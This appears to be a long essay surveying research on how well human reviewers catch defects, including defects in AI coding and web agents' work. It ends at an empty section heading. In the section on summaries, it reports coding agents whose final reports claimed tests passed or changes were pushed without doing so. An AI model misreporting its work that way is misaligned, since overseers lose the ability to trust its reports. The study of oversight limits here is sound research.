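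The closest thing to independent data comes from the Personal Software Process, a training course in which developers review their own work before testing it and log the time each step takes and every defect they find. The logs include defects found after the review, so researchers can estimate what share the review caught. That estimate is too high because it leaves out defects that nobody ever found.

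Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed data from the course and found that people who reviewed faster removed a smaller share of the defects, even after accounting for differences in ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, individual reviewers caught nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which also uses data from the course, reports that developers caught 53% of design defects in their design reviews. These reviewers caught less than 70% even though they went at half the speed that Cohen allows and knew what the code was for, because they had written it.

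Philip Koopman (2012), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, endorses most of SmartBear's advice in a blog post but thinks its recommended speeds are about twice as high as they should be. He recommends reviewing 100 to 200 lines an hour for one to two hours. He accepts that the company's tool might let people go faster but believes they would lose more than they saved. He mentions data he has seen but doesn't cite it, so his post is an expert's judgement, though it agrees with Kemerer and Paulk's result.

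The engineer would need five or six hours to review the billing migration's 2,400 lines at 400 to 500 lines an hour, or 12 to 24 hours at Koopman's speeds. If she worked at Koopman's speeds in two one-hour sessions a day, she would need six to twelve working days to review what the agent did in six hours.

### Experiments with seeded defects

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether reviewers give less attention to the end of a change. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. The researchers wrote a Java change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each, and planted one defect in the first file and an unrelated one in the last. One was a corner case in a discount rule, which failed to give customers at membership level 2 their 10% off. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program charge British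 customers the wrong shipping cost.

The researchers recruited developers online and asked them to review the change as they normally would, without telling them that it contained defects. Of the 372 people who opened the experiment, 106 did enough to be included. They randomly gave 56 of these participants a version with the corner-case defect in the first file and the missing-break defect in the last, and gave the other 50 the reverse order.

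| Seeded defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The gap for the corner case is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011), but the smaller gap for the missing break could easily be (p = 0.35). Fregnan and colleagues report that reviewers had 64% lower odds of finding the corner case when it came last. The odds, meaning the ratio of reviewers who found it to those who didn't, fell from 34:22 to 18:32. The 64% applies to the odds for only one of the two defects, though people who quote it often treat it as a probability or apply it to defects in general.

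Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, which fits the idea that attention declines during a review. Nearly three-quarters didn't notice the effect and thought the position of the corner-case defect had made no difference to whether they found it.

The order of the files explains only part of what reviewers missed. The change was about 250 lines long, well within the rule's size limit, and contained two defects, both mistakes that Java developers commonly make. Each participant could have found both, but across both versions they found 102 of a possible 212, or 48%. Thirty participants found neither.

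The researchers also looked for this pattern in 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub, only 26,685 of which had received any review comment from a person. In pull requests with two to ten files, files near the top of the list attracted more comments than files near the bottom. The pattern held after they accounted for the number of lines changed, the number of commenters and whether a file was a test. A comment isn't the same as a caught defect, but together with the experiment, this result suggests that reviewers check whatever comes last less thoroughly.

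The experiment kept the change at five files, so it doesn't show how detection varies with size. Fregnan and colleagues expected a stronger effect in larger changes but worried that people would abandon a longer review. Researchers can't easily ask volunteers to read 60 files, which helps explain why good data on large changes are scarce.

If large changes are hard to review, splitting them may help. di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* with 28 participants, 12 of them professional developers and 16 master's or doctoral students. The participants first added three features to a small open-source game to learn its code. Each then reviewed about 100 changed lines across seven files, which combined a new behaviour for one of the game's enemies with a reorganisation of existing code. The researchers had planted three defects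 in the change. Half of the participants received the whole change in one pull request, and the other half received two pull requests, one for the new behaviour and one for the reorganisation.

| Measure | One pull request (14 people) | Two pull requests (14 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
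| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if splitting made no difference. Only the drop in false alarms (complaints about correct code) is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Splitting did not lead reviewers to find more defects, finish sooner or understand the purpose of the change better. With 14 people in each group, a moderate benefit could have gone undetected, but reviewers given the split change found slightly fewer defects.

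That result makes sense if the number of defects reviewers find depends on how long they spend per line. Splitting a change doesn't reduce the total number of lines, and these reviewers spent no more time on them. In practice, splitting might still help if it persuades a reviewer to spend a separate hour on each part, or if different people review the parts. Splitting an agent's 2,400 lines into twelve pull requests and approving them all in one afternoon would probably do little except reduce the number of mistaken complaints.

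Both groups reviewed 420 to 450 lines an hour, which is within Cohen's limit, and the change was half the size he recommends. They found 37 of a possible 84 defects, or 44%, and only one of the 28 people found the third defect. These participants and Fregnan's were volunteers with little at stake, and the researchers needed defects hard enough that some people would miss them, so the rates shouldn't be used as estimates for a team reviewing its own product. But anyone who claims that a small change is safe because a person has read it needs to show evidence for that.

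One experiment, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), did compare sizes. According to di Biase and colleagues, it found that reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on longer, more complex ones. Baum and colleagues also studied working memory, the amount a person can keep in mind at once. Fregnan and colleagues report that, in that work, reviewers with more working memory were better at finding defects that involve several places in the code, but that it made little difference for other defects. Size may therefore matter for reasons besides reading time. For example, a reviewer might notice an error in how the new payment library handles refunds only if she remembers a file she read an hour earlier.

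### Records from large projects

In real projects, researchers have to work backwards from the defects that people eventually found. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) did this in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* for Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system, where every change goes through review. They used a case-control design, which is common in medicine, where researchers compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't and look for differences in their histories.

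The researchers searched the comments in 404,878 reviews for 105 security-related words and checked the results by hand, which left 516 reviews that had caught a security defect. To find reviews that had missed one, they traced 239 already-fixed security bugs back to the changes that introduced them, which gave 374 changes that reviewers had approved. The two groups came from separate searches, so their sizes don't show what share of defects reviewers caught.

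In Paul and colleagues' statistical model, the number of directories (folders of code) that a change touched separated the two groups better than any other attribute. They interpret the result as meaning that each additional directory multiplied the odds of catching the defect by 0.76, which would lower an even chance of catching it to 43%. This is the best evidence from a real project that reviewers miss more in bigger changes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of lines. Directories, files and changed lines were so closely correlated that the researchers kept only directories in the model. Reviewers may miss more because the change is longer, because it affects more parts of the system, or both.

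Reviewers also did much better with some kinds of defect than others. They caught all 53 uses of functions that programmers know to be dangerous and 109 of 122 errors in coordinating parallel processes, but only 9 of 81 failures to check a program's input properly and 3 of 65 uses of a resource that the program had already released. Paul and colleagues think the difference is how much a reviewer has to know. A reviewer can spot a dangerous function in a single line, but may have to follow an input through several files or run the program to see that nothing checks it. Part of the gap may come from their method, since their search words included the names of several dangerous functions and were bound to turn up reviews that mentioned them.

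Reviewers who had done a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a defect in it, but those who had done more reviews overall were more likely to miss one. The second result surprised the researchers, who suggest that frequent reviewers may be tired or rushed, or that spotting security problems takes skills that ordinary reviews don't teach. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and it covers only one project. If tiredness or haste is the cause, a rising review load could make reviewers miss more defects even when every pull request stays small.

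The largest recent retest found much weaker effects of size. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 pull requests with two or more files from 182 open-source projects. They counted reviewers as having missed a defect in a file if the next pull request to change that file fixed a bug in it.

Pull requests with two or three files had the highest share of files counted as defective, at over 60%. The share fell to 35% for pull requests with ten files and rose above 59% for those with more than 20. Overall, the correlation between the number of files and hidden defects was only 0.017. Rahman and colleagues suggest that medium-sized pull requests are best because tiny ones give reviewers too little context and huge ones wear them out.

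Their measure is too crude to support that. It counts 57% of files as defective, partly because it includes only files that somebody changed again later, which leaves out those that worked and were never touched again. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in the developers' notes, and two evaluators confirmed that this usually worked. But the researchers didn't check that a fix repaired something from the pull request just before it, and the bug could be years older. If people fix a file every week, almost any change to it will seem to have let a defect through. The sudden drop at exactly ten files also looks more like a quirk of a few projects than an effect of human attention. The study gives a reason to doubt that small pull requests are automatically safe, but little information about how many defects people miss in large ones.

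Their data on comments are more useful because they don't depend on guessing where the bugs were. Each additional file in a pull request lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by 8.7%. Going from 10 files to 20 would leave each file with about 40% of its earlier odds. With twice as many files, reviewers would comment on roughly the same number as before. This is close to the assumption behind Conley's objection, that reviewers give a fairly steady amount of feedback however much code they review. Reviewers may have read some of the uncommented files carefully, though, and comments weren't associated with fewer hidden defects in this data anyway.

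People still cite the 400-line rule. Duerschmid's online textbook, *Modern Code Review*, presents it as one of several "rigid numerical limits" on how much code people can take in, citing a 2025 study by Mariotto and colleagues. The study reportedly found that 66 to 75% of all defects detected in 212,687 pull requests were in those of 200 to 400 lines. That share doesn't measure how many defects reviewers missed in pull requests of any size, and it would change if developers submitted more pull requests of a different length.

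### Applying this to agents' changes

Studies support the advice to read slowly, since slower reviewers find more defects. They also show that files at the end of a list get less attention than those at the beginning, and reviewers seem to miss more security defects when a change is spread out. There is no good evidence for the 400-line threshold, or for the claim that a reviewer who respects it will find 70 to 90% of the defects. Teams may still have good reasons to keep pull requests short, since a short one is quicker to understand, discuss and undo.

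These studies all either examined changes far smaller than those agents can now produce or did not separate the effect of size from other factors. Di Biase and colleagues cite earlier research that found the median pull request on GitHub changed 20 lines. The billing migration is about ten times as long as the change in Fregnan's experiment and 24 times as long as the one in di Biase's. In the Chromium OS data, no change touched more than ten directories. Any detection rate for a 2,400-line change is therefore an extrapolation, and the exponential formula is only one way to calculate it.

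People also wrote most of these changes, which affects what a reviewer can know about the author. In the Chromium OS study, reviewers were slightly more likely to catch a defect when they and the author had often reviewed each other's work. Paul and colleagues suppose that these reviewers had learned what mistakes the author tended to make. Engineers can learn an agent's habits too, but those habits may change when its developer releases a new model.

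The difference might also matter for the annotated reviews at Cisco. Cohen credited the notes with making authors reread their work and fix it before anyone else saw it. Agents attach a description to almost everything they submit, but they can write one without checking their work. If the agent hasn't checked, the engineer doesn't get the benefit Cohen found. She also risks confirming what the description mentions and never asking about the rest, which Cohen ruled out for the Cisco reviewers.

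## Experiments with people checking the work of AI agents

People had written most of the code in the studies above. Two research teams have since tested how well people check an AI agent's work. Both teams found that reviewers missed about half of the unflagged errors, and that reviewers' confidence poorly predicted whether they had missed one.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. The interviewees checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been right several times in a row. Some did this deliberately, while others realised only when something went wrong, such as one who found that an article cited by the AI didn't exist. One described long exchanges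 that consisted mostly of replies like "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this".

The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that totals members' charges and refunds. A set of automated checks ran on the code, and the researchers controlled whether it was correct. Each participant got two functions of each kind:

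- correct code that passed the checks
- code with a silent defect, which also passed the checks
- code with a visible failure, which failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem

Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They couldn't hand in a function until it passed the checks, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

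Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They noticed four more but failed to repair them, so they detected about 45%. Dissanayake and colleagues say that participants readily identified the visible failures but give no rate. A rate would mean little, since nobody could finish those tasks without dealing with the failed checks.

| What the function does | Silent defect | Fixed by | Average confidence (1–5) |
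|---|---|---|---|
| Merges overlapping class times | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Builds a roster for each class | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Reports each machine's status | Uses the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Queues members on a waitlist | Uses the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
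| Merges duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Totals members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The rates differ so much between defects that the 39% depends heavily on which six the researchers chose. Three-quarters of participants caught the missing refunds, but they were checking one function against a short list of requirements. Finding the same mistake in a 60-file billing migration would be much harder.

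Participants' confidence hardly varied with how well they did. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks in which they left a silent defect unfixed. The researchers showed them how their solutions had performed after the first three functions, but average confidence on the silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 in the first half to 4.09 in the second.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects. They also spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative about whether they had fixed the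 defect than their confidence was. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed, though finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

The participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze. Overall, they shifted their gaze less often on tasks where they fixed the defect. Among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, that difference disappeared or reversed, so gaze was not a reliable sign of careful checking. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch didn't distinguish fixed from missed defects either.

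More experienced programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did, so practice in delegating may not teach people how to check the result.

### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking agents' work on tasks other than coding. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The team, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows users a trace with its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

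In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, as people might in a normal working day. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, these went wrong:

- 1 of 9 attempts to put a particular pizza in an online shopping cart
- 5 of 10 attempts to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site
- 10 of 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes

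These failure rates are for the person and the agent together, so they don't show how often people caught the agent's errors. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

The second study was closer to post-hoc review. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They had the full trace and one of three summaries the researchers had made by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to the evidence. The third, a specification summary, listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

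| Summary | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so some of the gap may be due to harder questions. Participants also spent longest with the specification, which might explain some of its advantage.

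For the final study, the researchers built the specification into the trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web and had about five minutes per answer.

| Measure | Original trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
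|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the data, with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate the result. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 41 seconds less with the new display, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing gives −0.67, and the correction brings it to −0.65. The minus sign means the new display was faster. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use the common convention that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium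 one and 0.8 a large one.

The confidence interval for the effect on time (−0.65) includes zero, so the new display may not have saved any time. The interval for the effect on confidence only just excludes zero. Both calculations treat the judgements as independent, although some came from the same person, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

Based on the published averages, participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, so the new display didn't help them catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants had wrongly rejected with the original trace.

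The green ticks next to completed requirements may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as complete also got a tick. The checklist therefore looked like independent verification, although it only repeated the agent's claims.

### Taking a reasonable process as proof

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, their most common explanation was that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still misread a price. The flowchart, which showed the process most prominently, had the lowest detection rate.

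Looking at the process did help some participants. One rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, as the question required. A missing step is good evidence of a wrong answer, but an agent can take every expected step and still be wrong, so a complete list of steps is only weak evidence of a correct one. In the billing migration, the agent would install the new library, replace the old calls and run the tests whether or not its code handled refunds correctly.

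Experiments with single AI answers, which are much shorter than an agent's trace, gave similar results. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in explanations of about four steps and showed them to 50 people in six formats. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model's reasoning was negatively correlated with error detection (r = −0.45).

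Seeing an AI's reasoning can also make people more likely to agree with its answer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants knew something relevant that the AI did not. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning and 81.7% of the time when they saw extensive reasoning. One possible remedy is to show the case against an answer along with the case for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. When people judged an answer correct, they were least often wrong if the explanation had given both its merits and its flaws.

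The way a model's reasoning is displayed doesn't matter much if people can easily check the answer themselves. *ReTrace* (2025) describes a test of three such displays. Participants judged correctness accurately in 16 or 17 of 18 cases with every display, which the researchers attributed to easy questions with clear answers. Reviewers probably rely on the reasoning most when they can't check the answer directly.

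### Long traces and short summaries

Participants in the first Magentic-UI study found the trace repetitive and too long, especially when they came back to it after doing something else. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed off. Checking this way catches errors that make the answer look strange, but misses plausible ones such as an invented youth price.

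Summaries of agents' work leave out most of what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,115 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. The low figure isn't a fault in itself, because any usable summary has to be selective. But reports were nearly as incomplete when developers left the agent's code alone as when they later changed or removed it, so an incomplete report is only a weak sign that the code will be changed or removed.

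Some reports also contained claims that the logs didn't support. In one, the agent claimed that all tests passed, although it had searched the test files but never run them. In another, the agent claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such command. The researchers read 99 claims and found no supporting action for 63. They had chosen the sample to cover different verdicts from an AI judge, so this isn't an estimate of how often agents' claims are unsupported.

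When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to match the plan more closely than the work (correlation 0.55). However, the method sorted every action into just six types, and most reports made only a few claims. If the pattern is real, summaries would tend to describe an orderly process even when the work had not followed one, and reviewers who take a reasonable process as proof of a good result would be especially likely to accept the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich didn't test this on human readers.

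### Tests that pass

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got with each silent defect.

| How the check ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible but different error | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
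| Fixed the defect | 28 |
| Total | 71 |

People kept checking after the tests passed in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 34 of the 71 they never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Many ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own work. One participant said of the test cases and automated checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

The more successful participants thought about what the tests left out. One noticed that the supplied example didn't cover differences between uppercase and lowercase letters, wrote a test for that requirement and saw it fail. For the function that totals charges, the most useful test was a charge followed by a refund of the same amount, which should leave a balance of zero. The defective code would pass a test with a cancelled charge, even though that test also seems relevant.

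Developers rely on tests in their everyday work too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, some of whom treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct. This shortcut is sensible if the tests cover everything that matters, but the experiment shows how often people fail to notice gaps in the tests, even after an explicit warning.

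### Criteria that shift during the task

A reviewer can find an error only by comparing the work with some standard, and participants in the first Magentic-UI study often changed their standard along the way. One asked for all the tuna appetisers, noticed that the agent had found five of the six and decided that this was "probably good enough". Others added items to their order once they saw the menu, or asked for a different format after seeing the result. Aquarium prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use different figures: the average, the highest price or the weekend price.

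People often discover what they want by seeing an attempt at it, so changing the criteria can be reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues allowed for this by judging each result against the participant's revised request. But changing the criteria also makes review less reliable, because someone who hasn't decided what a correct answer looks like may adopt the agent's choice as the standard. For example, an engineer who has never thought about how to round refunds might accept the agent's rounding rule because it seems sensible, even though the company's contracts require a different one.

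Participants liked the list of assumptions because it showed them choices they hadn't known they were making, such as which breed of dog the agent had used for a calculation. In the final study, though, several disagreed with an assumption and had no way to change it.

### Older research on automation

Psychologists and engineers studied similar problems long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. Later researchers found that reliable automation makes people monitor it less, which they called complacency, and that people who are "out of the loop" find it harder to understand what a system is doing. Most of this research was on people monitoring machines as they ran rather than reviewing finished work. Someone reviewing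 finished code can take her time and run it again, so slow reactions matter less, but loss of practice and complacency could still be problems.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a pattern that may reflect complacency. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct function came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second group contained six people, and the functions differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. If the effect is real, a single success may be enough to make people less careful. Reviewers of a good agent would then be less careful most of the time, because most of the work they review follows work that was correct.

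Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second half, after they had seen their earlier results. Their checks became better targeted, though no more frequent. The feedback might explain the improvement, but so might practice with the tasks.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised web agents in real time were more cautious and often stopped tasks when the agent did something unexpected. But supervising took more mental effort and narrowed their attention, so they noticed fewer of the websites' manipulative features.

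### What nobody has tested

No experiment appears to have varied the length of an agent's work and measured how many errors people find. The closest comparison with human participants is in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, which found that people agreed with the AI almost equally often when shown brief reasoning (81.3%) and extensive reasoning (81.7%). But it measured agreement with a recommendation, not whether people caught errors in a long piece of work.

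Two related studies tested AI systems instead of people. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) kept an answer the same, varied how elaborate the accompanying trace was, and had a language model do the checking. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that existing automated methods for finding the step where an agent's run went wrong were 35–50% accurate on short runs and less than 15% accurate on long ones. People may also struggle more with longer runs, but they read differently from language models, so the size of the drop could be very different.

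Reviewing more at once could also help in some cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it, because the reviewer can then judge related actions together. The engineer might notice that two files of the billing migration handle refunds differently only if she sees both. An experiment would have to separate this benefit from the drawbacks of reading more at once.

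The results of the existing experiments can't simply be extrapolated to long agent outputs. Participants checked single functions or single answers in about four to eleven minutes. They hadn't worked on the code or the questions before and had little reason to care about the result. An engineer who knows her company's billing system and has to answer for its mistakes might do better. But half or more of the tasks in these experiments contained errors, and some participants began to suspect a trick. People who see mostly good work have less reason to look hard, so they might do worse.

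Small samples are also a problem. To have the usual 80% chance of finding a drop in the detection rate from 60% to 40%, researchers would need about 100 reviews of short work and 100 of long work. If the long work were a 2,400-line change that takes five or six hours to read, the long reviews alone would take skilled engineers 500 to 600 hours.

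## Company records of review after the arrival of coding agents

Unlike experiments, which show what reviewers miss in a few minutes of checking, company records can show what a company does when code arrives faster than its people can read it. However, the records don't include the number of defects that reviewers missed. Two recent studies of such records describe different responses. At one software company, reviewers approved many more changes without comment, and a growing share of changes got no human review. Across several hundred firms, reviews took longer and drew more comments.

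### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers the goal of using AI to merge twice as many pull requests. Hao He and colleagues analysed what followed in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (revised November 2026), using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

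The doubling alone doesn't show that AI caused it, since managers were also pressing for more output. The researchers therefore used staggered difference-in-differences, which compares developers who started using AI tools in different months. Suppose Ana starts in July and Ben in November. Between June and August, Ana goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, and Ben from 20 to 24. Ben wasn't using AI yet, so the method attributes his extra four to something that affected everyone, such as pressure from the new target. It attributes only the other six of Ana's ten to AI. It makes this comparison around each developer's starting month and averages the results.

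In the researchers' preferred version, the calculation is a regression:

log(y) = α + γ + βA

y is the number of pull requests a developer opened in a month, α is that developer's usual level, and γ captures whatever affected all developers that month. A is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 otherwise, so β measures the effect of using AI. The estimate of β is 0.20, which means about 22% more pull requests on average over the whole period. The gain grew as developers used the tools more. At the level of use in April 2026, the researchers estimate a gain of 46%, well below the raw doubling.

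The method assumes that without AI, developers who started in a given month would have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption. But a developer might start using AI and working weekends in the same month, and the estimate would then include the effect of both. The simplest form of the method also compares late starters with people who started earlier and whose output is still rising. The researchers also used two methods that avoid this comparison and estimated average gains of 14% and 18%. Neither gain was statistically significant at the 0.05 level, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

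This design can't be used for the company's review figures because a change in how a company reviews code affects everyone at once, leaving no comparison group. He et al. describe those figures as trends and don't estimate how much of the change AI caused.

### How reviewers handled three times as many changes

By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. Each author was also producing about twice as many, so the number of authors must have grown by about half too. The ratio of reviewers to authors therefore stayed about the same, and each reviewer's load doubled because each author's output did. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which the number of pull requests per reviewer doesn't reflect.

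The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Silent approvals stayed at about half. The table shows roughly how many pull requests were in each group, starting from a total of 100 in early 2025. The last two rows are calculated by subtraction.

| Human review | Share before | Share after | Number before (of 100) | Number after (of 310) |
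|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more changes in total, but the number of reviewers also grew by half, so each commented on about as many as before. This matches the researchers' finding that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Silent approvals per reviewer doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for careful review, and most of the additional changes got either a quick approval or no review. Giving twice as many silent approvals also leaves a reviewer less time for each.

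The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. About 68% had a human review, so at least half of all pull requests must have had both. Late in the period, the company also began letting an automated system approve some changes. He and colleagues conclude that AI review replaced some human review.

The change also shows in how long pull requests took. He and colleagues tracked the time within which nine out of ten merged changes went from first commit to merge (the 90th percentile). For all changes, it rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and then fell. For changes with a human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall figure fell because fewer changes received a human comment.

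The researchers also compared pull requests labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written ones got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge. They didn't need more rounds of revision, and people were just as likely to review them. He and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers engaged more, rather than that authors did more rework. But the code might also be harder to follow, or authors with more changes in progress might take longer to answer comments. The company chose which changes to label, so the results may also reflect differences between the tasks people gave to AI and those they did themselves.

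### What a flat revert rate leaves open

At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo merged changes that cause trouble, fell slightly. One might expect more reverts if weaker review were letting many more bad changes through. The share of pull requests that were merged also changed little, from 91% to 85%. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out some loss of quality.

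The merge rate is the weaker evidence because it depends on the reviewers whose behaviour changed. A team that approves everything without reading it will have a high merge rate.

The revert rate is a better measure, but it would barely move even if review got much worse. Suppose one change in ten contains a defect, reviewers who write comments catch half of the defects in the changes they review, and reviewers who approve without commenting catch none. If the share of changes that get comments falls from 39% to 21%, the share of all changes that go out with a defect rises from about 8.1% to 9.0%. If one in five of those is reverted, the revert rate rises from 1.6% to 1.8%, which would be hard to tell apart from normal monthly variation. But the company now makes three times as many changes, so the number of defects that get through rises from about 8 to 27 for every 100 changes it used to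 make.

In this invented example, reviewers caught only two defects in ten even before AI, because most changes never got a comment. A flat revert rate might therefore mean that review at this company had never prevented many of the problems that lead to reverts.

Teams often fix a defect without undoing the change that caused it. The researchers estimate that in April 2026, AI use multiplied the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests and 1.4 for reverts. The data didn't include the company's issue tracker, so nobody can tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones. If agents make fixes easier to write, developers might also choose them over reverts more often, which would lower the revert rate without any improvement in quality.

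He and colleagues tried to test whether AI-written changes needed more repairs. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of merging an AI-written change than within seven days of merging another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests that people who merge AI-written code are simply busier. The difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78). This is a reasonable check, but it only covers fixes by the same author within at most 14 days. If the billing migration's refund routine rounded every amount down by a cent and a colleague found the bug six months later, the change would still count as a success in all of these measures.

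AI-written pull requests in the study were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, meaning they were less likely to undo other changes. This doesn't show that people undid AI-written changes less often.

### Slower review across 655 firms

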